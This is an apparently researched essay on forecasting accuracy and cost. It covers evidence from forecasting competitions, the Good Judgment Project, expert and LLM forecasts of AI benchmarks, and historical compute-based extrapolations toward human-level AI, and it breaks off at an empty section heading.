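Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that the best method in the test of 998 series, damped trend, was conservative. Damped trend extends the recent trend but weakens it with each step into the future. They also agreed to count a textbook that the critics had suggested, which changed their tally of papers for and against the rule from 102–3 to 102–4.

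Green and colleagues' reply to another commentator, Paul Goodwin, is more relevant to upkeep costs. Goodwin had asked what it costs to follow the guidelines. They answered that most are cheap to follow but some are not, especially the one to search for all the important knowledge about a problem, and that decision-makers should weigh the expected gain in accuracy against the expense.

### The Makridakis competitions

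A competition avoids some of these problems because the organisers choose the data and the scoring, and specialists enter their own methods. Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run the best-known series of these competitions, from M1 in 1982 to M6.

M1 tested forecasts of 1,001 time series, many from business and economics, up to 18 months ahead. The two simplest suitable methods were a basic form of exponential smoothing and a forecast of no change after seasonal adjustment. Green and Armstrong calculated that the percentage errors of these two methods were on average 34% lower than those of 16 more complex methods. However, that average includes some very poor entries. Robert McLaughlin reanalysed the forecasts from 15 methods and found that the no-change forecast beat the more sophisticated methods in nine of 15 comparisons.

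M2 (1993) was much smaller, with 23 monthly series in the comparison that Green and Armstrong use. Five of the entrants were expert forecasters who had information about the causes behind the numbers. Simple methods had 27% lower errors than the average of these experts and two statistical models.

The M3 competition (2000) used 3,003 series. The winner was Theta, a fairly simple method that splits a series into components and extrapolates them separately. The average advantage of simple methods fell to less than 1%. Green and Armstrong attribute the drop to entrants learning from the earlier competitions and submitting variants of the simple methods. Neural networks still did badly, with errors 3.4% larger than those of damped trend.

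The pattern changed in 2018 with M4, which had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. The organisers reported that the hybrid's error was nearly 10% lower than that of their benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. No entry that used only machine learning beat this benchmark.

In M5 (2020), machine learning won outright. Teams forecast daily sales of Walmart products, with 30,490 series at the most detailed level. The winner averaged several models built with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its error was about 22% lower than that of the best exponential smoothing benchmark, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark. In M6, which ran in 2022 and 2023, teams forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank by return. Fewer than a quarter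 of them beat a benchmark that gave every rank the same probability.

Complex methods improved partly because entrants stopped fitting each series separately. Smyl's neural network and the LightGBM models learned patterns from thousands of series at once, so they could estimate many parameters without the variance that comes from fitting them to one short series.

A newer competition, VN1, drew over 250 participants in 2024 and used about 15,000 weekly sales series. Its organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, describes the results in the forecasting journal Foresight (2025). Most of the top entrants used LightGBM, usually averaged with other models. The score adds the average error to the overall bias, both as percentages of sales, so lower is better. The winners scored 46.4% and the no-change forecast 50.7%, which put the one participant who submitted it in 12th place. Vandeput attributes part of the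 no-change forecast's success to the forecast period starting just after the year-end sales. Those sales inflated the forecasts from his other benchmark, a 12-week moving average, which scored 80.5%.

Weather forecasters now have a live competition in which teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* (2026) reports that 42 teams took part in the first two 13-week periods. Because the contest is live, entrants can't adjust a method to fit outcomes they already know, which is a risk in every backtest of a method for forecasting AI progress.

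### Why averaging works

Many of the winning entries were averages of several forecasts. If a shop sells 100 units and two forecasts had predicted 90 and 120, their errors are −10 and +20. The average forecast, 105, is off by 5 because the two errors partly cancel. If the forecasts had been 110 and 120, the average would have been off by 15, which is between their errors of 10 and 20.

For two errors e₁ and e₂, the squared error of the average is

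((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)²/4

The squared error of the averaged forecast is 250 − 225 = 25 in the example with opposite errors, and 250 − 25 = 225 when both errors are on the same side. It is never larger than the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors, and the more the forecasts disagree, the larger the reduction.

Armstrong's 1984 review lists studies in which averaging two methods reduced error by between 12% and 80%, compared with the typical error of the methods averaged. Averaging was certain to reduce error by this measure, so only the size of the reduction is informative, and the samples were small. A harder test is to compare the average with the better of the two forecasts. If the errors are independent and neither forecast is biased, the average is more accurate in the long run as long as the worse forecast's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better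 one's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3. Armstrong also cites a study of 80 monthly series in which adding another forecast usually improved even the best one.

Giving more weight to the better forecast should help, but the forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors, and with few observations those estimates add error. Green and Armstrong cite a study of school revenues in which a complex way of combining forecasts raised the error from 5.5% to 10.7%. In 1984, Armstrong advised forecasters to begin with the cheapest method, add others that are as different as possible, and weight them equally. More recently, Hyndman (2026), in *Report NEP-FOR-2026-07-13*, lists a study by König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues of 516 algorithms for aggregating forecasts. Judging by its title, the study challenges the idea that the results are predictable.

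### What extra accuracy costs

Averaging two forecasts means maintaining two models. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) measured the computing time and accuracy of ten single models and eight averages on data from M5 and VN1. The table shows some of the results, with errors relative to those of a naive forecast on past data.

| Method | M5 error | M5 computing time | VN1 error | VN1 computing time |
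|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 3.2 hours | 6.535 | 4 minutes |
| Most accurate single model | 0.739 | 4.3 hours | 1.554 | 16 minutes |
| Average of the two most accurate | 0.741 | 16.6 hours | 1.478 | 37 minutes |
| Average of the four most accurate | 0.743 | 25.7 hours | 1.530 | 7.9 hours |

On the M5 data, averaging the two best models took nearly four times as long as running the best one and was no more accurate. On VN1, averaging the two best models reduced the error by 5% and took a little over twice as long, while averaging four was slower and less accurate than averaging two. Averaging had a clearer advantage on M5 in estimating uncertainty. The four-model average estimated it 2% better than the single model that was best at point forecasts, but took six times as long to compute.

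Linear regression was within 3% of the best model on M5, but its error was more than four times as large on VN1. A forecaster could not have known which result to expect without testing the model.

The VN1 entrants reported their own running times. The winners' forecast took 262 minutes to compute, mostly because it included an ARIMA model. The runners-up scored 0.2 points worse with a program that took two hours to tune and 10 minutes to run. The ninth-placed entrant used 180 hours of computer time for tuning and beat the no-change forecast by 0.2 points.

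Forecasters can sometimes reduce computing time without losing accuracy. In the same issue of Foresight, Fotios Petropoulos and Evangelos Spiliotis describe how cutting a set of 30 exponential smoothing models to eight reduced computing time by 70% and improved accuracy by 10% on about 50,000 monthly series. In another test, on over 300 series, trying six values for the smoothing parameter was as good as a finer search and took about 90% less time.

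Petropoulos and Spiliotis list staff among the costs of forecasting, including analysts, engineers and the planners who adjust the results, but the savings they report are in computing. Goodwin gives some evidence about staff in his farewell article for the journal. He and two colleagues analysed about 147,000 company demand forecasts and found that planners often adjusted the computer's forecasts because of irrelevant information. The adjustments took paid staff time and significantly reduced accuracy, especially when they were upward.

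### What carries over to AI progress

In Zanotti's tests on M5 data, every series had at least 730 daily values, and the models forecast 28 days ahead. METR's time-horizon series begins with AI models from 2019, so a forecast made in 2026 for 2032 uses about seven years of data to predict six years ahead. Green and colleagues recommend particular caution when the forecast period is longer than the period covered by the data. The guideline is hard to disagree with, though they admit that only one comparative study supports it.

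The success of machine learning in M4 and M5 is a poor argument for detailed models of AI progress. Those methods learned from thousands of similar series, and no comparable set of data exists for AI progress. The AI Futures Model also differs from them because its developers choose which causes to include and set many of its parameters by hand. The experts in M2, who knew about causes and still lost to simple methods, are a closer comparison, but they forecast only up to 15 months ahead.

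Some old evidence favours causal models for long-range forecasts. In a footnote to his 1978 review, Armstrong reports that three studies had compared causal models with other methods over long horizons, and that the causal models were more accurate in all three. Two of these studies were his own. He also cites two studies in which the advantage of causal models grew with the horizon. This is very little evidence, but it concerns long horizons, which AI forecasters also face, and it comes from a critic of complex methods.

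The simple methods that won the early competitions don't transfer directly to AI progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecast of no change is three doublings too low after a year. A damped trend, which assumes that growth slows over time, is a more serious candidate. If each quarter's growth, in doublings, is 90% of the previous quarter's, the damped forecast predicts about 3.8 doublings over two years, while a straight line on a log scale predicts six. Damping did well in the competitions because many trends in sales and economic data fade. If AI progress doesn't fade, damping would make the two-year forecast too low by a factor of more than four.

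Averaging is easier to transfer to AI forecasting because it doesn't require a long record. Its benefit depends on how different the forecasts' errors are. If two equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by only 5%. The errors of a trend extrapolation and a detailed model that both start from METR's time horizons may well be that correlated, since any flaw in the measurements would push both forecasts in the same direction.

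## How forecasters spend limited time, and what it does for accuracy

The Makridakis competitions mostly compared methods that run on a computer. Forecasts of AI progress depend more on human judgement, and a person with ten spare hours can spend them learning forecasting, working through one hard question or revising old answers. The best evidence on these choices comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania. It took part in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015.

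### The Good Judgment Project

In a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for questions with definite answers, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran an experiment during the first two years. The project recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned them to conditions. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams of up to 25 people. After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters.

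Volunteers chose their own questions, could revise their forecasts at any time and earned the same payment regardless of accuracy. The tournament's Brier scores ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scored 0.5. The table shows average second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
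|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no course | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, with course | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Both the course and team membership were randomly assigned, so the differences between the first four rows are good evidence of cause and effect. Teamwork helped more than the course, but it took more time because members shared articles and argued over them. The course took less than an hour and its benefit lasted the whole season, although in the second year it did little for people in teams.

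Waiting improved accuracy as much as anything the project did. People working alone without the course cut their score (lower is more accurate) from 0.46 in the first week to 0.26 in the last, largely because news arrived. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week, so they were about as accurate at the start as ordinary volunteers were at the end. Their lead may have come from proven skill, from working with people of similar ability, or from forecasting more often (7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members), but nobody randomised these factors separately.

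### Effort and revision

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the habits of 743 volunteers with their errors over the same two years. People who revised more, measured by the number of forecasts they made per question, had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.49). So did people who spent longer looking at a question before answering (−0.30). The number of questions they attempted had no significant correlation with error. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in error that each habit can account for, which is about 24% for revision and 9% for time spent on a question.

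Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied revision more closely in *Small steps to accuracy*, with 515 volunteers and 481 questions from all four years. They measured separately how often people revised, how far they moved each time and how often they re-entered the same number. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and later drops to 9%. She has confirmed her forecast once and revised it twice, by an average of 28 percentage points. The average volunteer revised once per question and moved by 20 points.

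Atanasov and colleagues split each person's questions at random into two halves and used habits in one half to predict accuracy in the other. They estimated that an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. Someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would score 0.33, as would someone who changed their forecast by 10 points at a time instead of 20. Forecasters who re-entered the same number scored slightly worse, despite the extra work.

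People who revised often were no more accurate than others on their first forecast but much more accurate on their last. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news. People who revised in small steps were already more accurate on their first forecast, and they showed no more effort than anyone else. Small steps are therefore mainly a sign that someone started close to the right answer. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating every forecast with larger or smaller steps. Enlarging the steps by 20% to 30% made the final scores 0.3% better. Shrinking them made the scores up to 4% worse, so a forecaster who copied the small steps without the good start would do slightly worse.

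The correlation between revision and accuracy doesn't measure how much an extra hour of revision would improve a forecast. The project randomly assigned people to the course and to teams, but let them decide how often to revise. Mellers and colleagues note that knowledgeable people may put in more effort because they enjoy forecasting, or that effort may make people more knowledgeable. People can also revise when they see useful news, so revising on a fixed schedule might improve accuracy less. Late forecasts are also easier because part of the answer is already known, so people who revise just before a question closes will tend to score better.

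The randomised course offers a partial check. People who took it revised about 15% more often, though this difference could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that more frequent revision explained 17% of the course's effect on accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2% to 35%, which includes zero. They also found a weaker link between revision and accuracy among superforecasters, who already made about five forecasts per question. Going from one forecast to two or three probably improves accuracy more than going from five to six.

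Even if the whole correlation were causal, the course would still improve accuracy more per hour. Volunteers answered about 65 questions in the second year, so moving from 1.7 to 2.8 forecasts per question would have meant about 72 extra forecasts. At two minutes each, these would have taken nearly two and a half hours and improved the score by 0.03. The course took an hour at most and improved the score by 0.02.

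### Triage

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to triage their questions and spend their time on those of intermediate difficulty. More work adds little on clock-like questions, where a simple rule gets close to the answer, or on cloud-like ones, where even elaborate models do no better than guessing. This resembles ranking studies by the value of information per hour, except that the forecaster judges the difficulty without calculating it.

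The tournament gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of others in the same condition, which encouraged forecasters to answer only where they expected to beat that average. A small organisation can do much the same by adopting a published median wherever it has no special knowledge.

Extra effort doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. For example, one question from the first year was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate of such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. This doesn't necessarily mean the teams reasoned badly.

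AI forecasters face the same choice, and three typical questions show how far the advice carries over.

### A benchmark score in the next few months

A benchmark score should be easy to predict a few months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asks for such predictions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. In regular rounds, they forecast numbers or dates and explain their reasons in writing, and the institute publishes the median for each group.

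The experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast in late 2025 was that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

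This miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. A score of 33% means five solved. Before that, the four best models had solved one each. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, and with many models taking the test, one of them could do so by luck. The experts were still wrong about the question as asked, and the institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

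The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also look low. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, but an AI model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If the record doubled every four months, it would pass 3.5 hours about three weeks later and eight hours before the end of 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the experts' date to be right, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than three years.

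Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Extending the trend would have been quicker and more accurate in this case.

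Extending a trend won't predict sudden jumps. In December 2024 the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced a single model. AI benchmarks differ in this way from the tournament's political questions. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where big shifts are common, such as in clinical drug trials, where data come out in a few informative steps. AI benchmark scores come out in a similar way. A forecaster can spend a few minutes on the trend and the latest results, then wait for the next major release and accept that the revision may be large.

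### A capability index in a year

An index that combines many benchmarks is less affected by a jump on one of them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, and her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) required only one addition. The best model then had a score of 154, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169.

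In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. If the top score keeps rising at the pace Cotra assumed, it will end the year near 172, three points above her forecast. If nobody releases a better model, it will end two points below. Either error would be less than three months of progress, which is very good for a forecast that a reader could reproduce in a minute.

More work on the same data would have changed little. Epoch AI later put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and using that figure would have lowered the one-year forecast by 1.5 points, or about five weeks of progress. Extra hours might have helped if spent on whether the trend was about to break, for example because computing power was running short, since that is where effort can change a one-year forecast of an index.

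Cotra's other forecasts had more mixed results. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, so her median implied a doubling about every five months. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time. Her forecast was probably too low, and the shortage of long tasks may make it hard to score.

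Cotra's revenue forecast has already turned out too low, if press reports are right. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Those two companies alone would make about $135 billion. Cotra had put a 20% chance on more than $300 billion, so her range easily covers these figures.

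She had also forecast too low a year before, predicting $17 billion when the survey's organisers counted $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure they supplied was too low, which may explain part of the miss. Her 2025 benchmark forecasts were nearly all too high. Her list for 2026 therefore offers some support for quick forecasts of a steady index, but it is weak evidence of her general accuracy because most of its numbers depend on the same thing, the overall pace of AI progress.

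### The date of a distant milestone

The year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is much harder to predict. In the 2026 round, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Headlines that give 2050 as the date leave out this condition. Accounting for the 20% chance that it isn't met lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% and moves the median year to about 2057.

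Asking more experts would not narrow this range much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to the uncertainty each expert reports. If long discussions brought all the experts to the same view, the half due to their own uncertainty would remain, and the typical spread would shrink by only about 30%.

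Some of these questions are also hard to word and report. For one, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after readers objected to the wording. The distinction matters because an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely might expect nearly everyone to recognise it if it happened.

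A team can put far more work into forecasting a distant date than a survey respondent does. The AI Futures Project revised its model twice in 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their modelling and evidence had noticeably improved, while their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. The improvements made them somewhat more confident, which has some value, but anyone who had kept the previous date would have been almost as well informed.

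The bigger change had come in the spring, when Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. Reducing the requirement by a factor of three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at a doubling time of four months. A forecaster can therefore move the date more by revising one judgement, which takes a moment, than by doing months of modelling.

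Tetlock and Gardner's rule implies that a forecaster should spend little time on such distant dates. But their rule is meant to produce a good average score in a tournament, where every question counts equally. A government preparing for automated AI research needs an answer to this particular question, and for a decision of that size, even a small improvement in accuracy may be worth many hours. Judging a date to be distant is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If the result covers the prize problem and mathematicians accept it, the question will be settled 14 years before the 2040 deadline.

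### Automated forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts too, and they take very little human time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run in-house bots that search the internet, work from a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast each question five times and submit a combined answer. Once someone has written the prompt, each question uses some computing, while the professionals whom Metaculus compared with the bots had two days per question.

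The main test of AI forecasters' accuracy is ForecastBench, which Fred Zhang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues built from 1,000 regularly updated questions. The questions are about future events, so a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, on a scale where lower is better and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that bots are more accurate than the general public, about as accurate as active amateur forecasters, and less accurate than the best human forecasters.

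The comparison with superforecasters favours the superforecasters. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted, it sets one model against the median of a crowd, and combining forecasts reduces error. But the scores may overstate the models' skill. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5 largely copied prediction-market prices when its prompt included them. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, so they gave users little information that the market didn't already provide for free. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a reason to look for such flaws, but these numbers are hard to explain in any other way.

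According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested that skill more directly, giving six models questions built from 4,760 scientific advances, about a quarter of them in AI. Asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six models were right close to 50% of the time, compared with 57% for always answering "no".

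Every model predicted dates that were too late on average. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Part of this lateness comes from the test's design, because Wu and colleagues only asked for the dates of advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten advances each had an even chance of arriving by then, a sensible forecaster would name a date around March 2026 for all ten. The test would include only the advances that arrived by then, so the forecaster would look too late on every one of them.

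One example avoids this problem because the researchers asked for forecasts before the outcome was known. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

Wu and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4o whether each of 100 advances in AI would happen, giving both the same background material. People were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. However, the people answered after many of the events had taken place. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and even the newest of the six models, GPT-5.4, is older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

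Current evidence suggests that a bot is a low-cost way to get a first forecast on the many questions for which an organisation would otherwise have none. But it is a poor complement to an expert panel on AI benchmarks, because the experts forecast too little progress and the models forecast it too late. An average of the two would still underestimate the pace of progress.

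## The record of simple extrapolations of AI trends

The easiest way to forecast AI progress, and to keep the forecast up to date, is to extend a single trend. People have done this since the 1970s, at first with the price of computing and more recently with test results and company revenue. Some of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can check how well the method works.

### Computing power and the brain

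The oldest method is to estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs and extrapolate the price of computing to find when a machine of that power becomes affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the method's pioneers, describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) how his estimates changed over three decades. In 1974 he put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times more than the computers that AI researchers were using. The cost of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and he thought that a programme on the scale of Apollo could connect a million chips and match the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s nobody had started such a programme, and he estimated that a supercomputer could match the brain in 20 years if people worked on it as hard as they did in weapons laboratories.

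In the mid-1980s he based his estimate on the retina, which scientists understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take about 10⁹ operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. A decade later he scaled by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

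The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made similar extrapolations. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brain's operations per second | Forecast for hardware | Forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | mid-1980s, with an Apollo-scale effort | none given |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | within about 50 years |
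| Moravec, late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer by about 2030 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer around 2023 | 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | none given | supercomputer with 10¹⁸ by 2020 | most likely 2025, mean 2028 |

Kurzweil's hardware date comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can.

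The estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, but the forecast dates differ far less because the trend is exponential. In 2000 Kurzweil told a sceptic who thought he was underestimating the brain that an error of a factor of a thousand would move his date by nine years, and a factor of a million would move it by 17. Moravec's date hardly moved when he revised his forecast in the 1990s. He now required ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, but new data showed that costs were falling faster than he had assumed, which roughly offset the change.

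The hardware forecasts have held up well. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* extended the trend to predict a $10 million supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million in 2004. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, found hardware prices fairly consistent with Moravec's 1997 graph. The graph implied a price of about $1 for a billion operations per second, and she estimated the actual price at $3, an error of 1.6 doublings after 18 years. Legg forecast 10¹⁸ operations per second 11 years ahead, and the supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022, two years late.

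The forecasts of AI itself are much harder to judge. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Moravec's of 2040 are still in the future. Moravec's early dates depended on programmes that nobody funded, so those forecasts were never tested. There is also disagreement about what he forecast in 1988. Some later summaries list it as human-level AI by 2010, but the passage with that date is about the supercomputer.

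One of Moravec's nearer forecasts clearly failed. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, he expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds roughly like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Households in 2010 could buy small robot vacuum cleaners, but nothing like the robots he described. He had been right about the price of computing, but people had not used it to build what he expected.

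To predict when human-level AI will arrive from a computing trend, a forecaster also has to know how quickly algorithms will improve and how much computing power is enough at each stage. Legg (2009) recognised this in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* and concluded that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that, to justify such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased.

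Legg kept the same forecast in 2011, and his view has changed little since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now gives a 50% chance that an AI able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform will arrive by 2028. He expects one that covers the whole range of human cognition three to six years later. The older forecast was for "roughly human level" AI, which could mean either, so it could be off by about three to nine years. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, says that most forecasts of human-level AI also fail to define the ability they are about.

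This record is also selective. People remember Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg because their dates look reasonable today, when many forecasters expect human-level AI within a decade or so. A fair record would include everyone who used the same method and got a date that now looks unreasonable. Still, the method took little work, and its one real extrapolation, of the price of computing, held up well over decades. Sarma and colleagues also count computing trends among the inputs with predictive value, since these trends follow from hardware economics.

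### Which years to fit

METR's time horizons made it possible to extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of what they run on. METR estimates each time horizon from how the AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data. METR then plots the logarithm of each time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

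log₂ h = a + t/T

Here h is the time horizon, t the release date, a the starting level and T the doubling time. The equation has only two parameters, but the forecaster also has to choose which years to include, and that choice matters more than almost anything else.

For 2019 to 2025, METR gave a doubling time of 207 days. In its January 2026 table, the doubling time for data since 2024 was 89 days. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 60 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February 2025, and wants the time horizon in early February 2026, 346 days later. The longer doubling time gives

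2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

and the shorter one gives

2^(346/89) ≈ 15 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. The slower forecast was therefore too low by 1.9 doublings, and the faster one was too high by 0.3. At the actual pace of one doubling every 97 days, those errors equal about six months and one month, respectively.

The comparison is unfair to the slower line because METR fitted the 89-day figure with hindsight, using AI models released during 2025 that nobody could have included in a forecast made that February. But forecasters at the time did have some evidence of a faster trend. As Ho and colleagues note, METR's original 2025 study had already identified a possible acceleration in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. A four-month doubling time would have given about 7 hours, which is too low by 0.7 doublings,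 or between two and three months. That is a fairer estimate of how accurate a well-informed person could have been by extending a trend line.

The measurements are not strictly comparable either, because in March 2026 METR corrected an error and lowered recent values by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. That is as large as the faster line's entire error but far too small to explain the slower line's error.

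Choosing how many years of data to extrapolate from involves a trade-off between bias and variance, so using only the most recent data is not always best. A long window includes years when progress was slower, which biases the slope, while a short one has few points, which makes the slope noisy. With evenly spaced data, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope almost three times as large.

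Suppose the true doubling time is four months in the earlier example of ten quarterly measurements with noise of half a doubling. A line through all ten points gives an estimate between about 3.7 and 4.3 months two times in three. With only the last five points, that range widens to 3.3 to 5.1 months. The shorter window is better only if the true pace has changed by more than that.

The choice of doubling time has a larger effect on distant forecasts. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from a time horizon of 12 hours. AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working year in spring 2030 if the horizon doubled every 207 days, or in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

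Published work does not always mention the choice of fitting window. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (February 2026) extended a trend fitted to 2019–2025, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, and concluded that AI systems would be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Its projection does not mention that a different and equally defensible window gives a doubling every four months, which would make the factor about 260,000, more than 200 times as large. Neither number should be taken literally, since a time horizon 1,000 times as long doesn't obviously make a system 1,000 times as capable.

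### A break in the capability index

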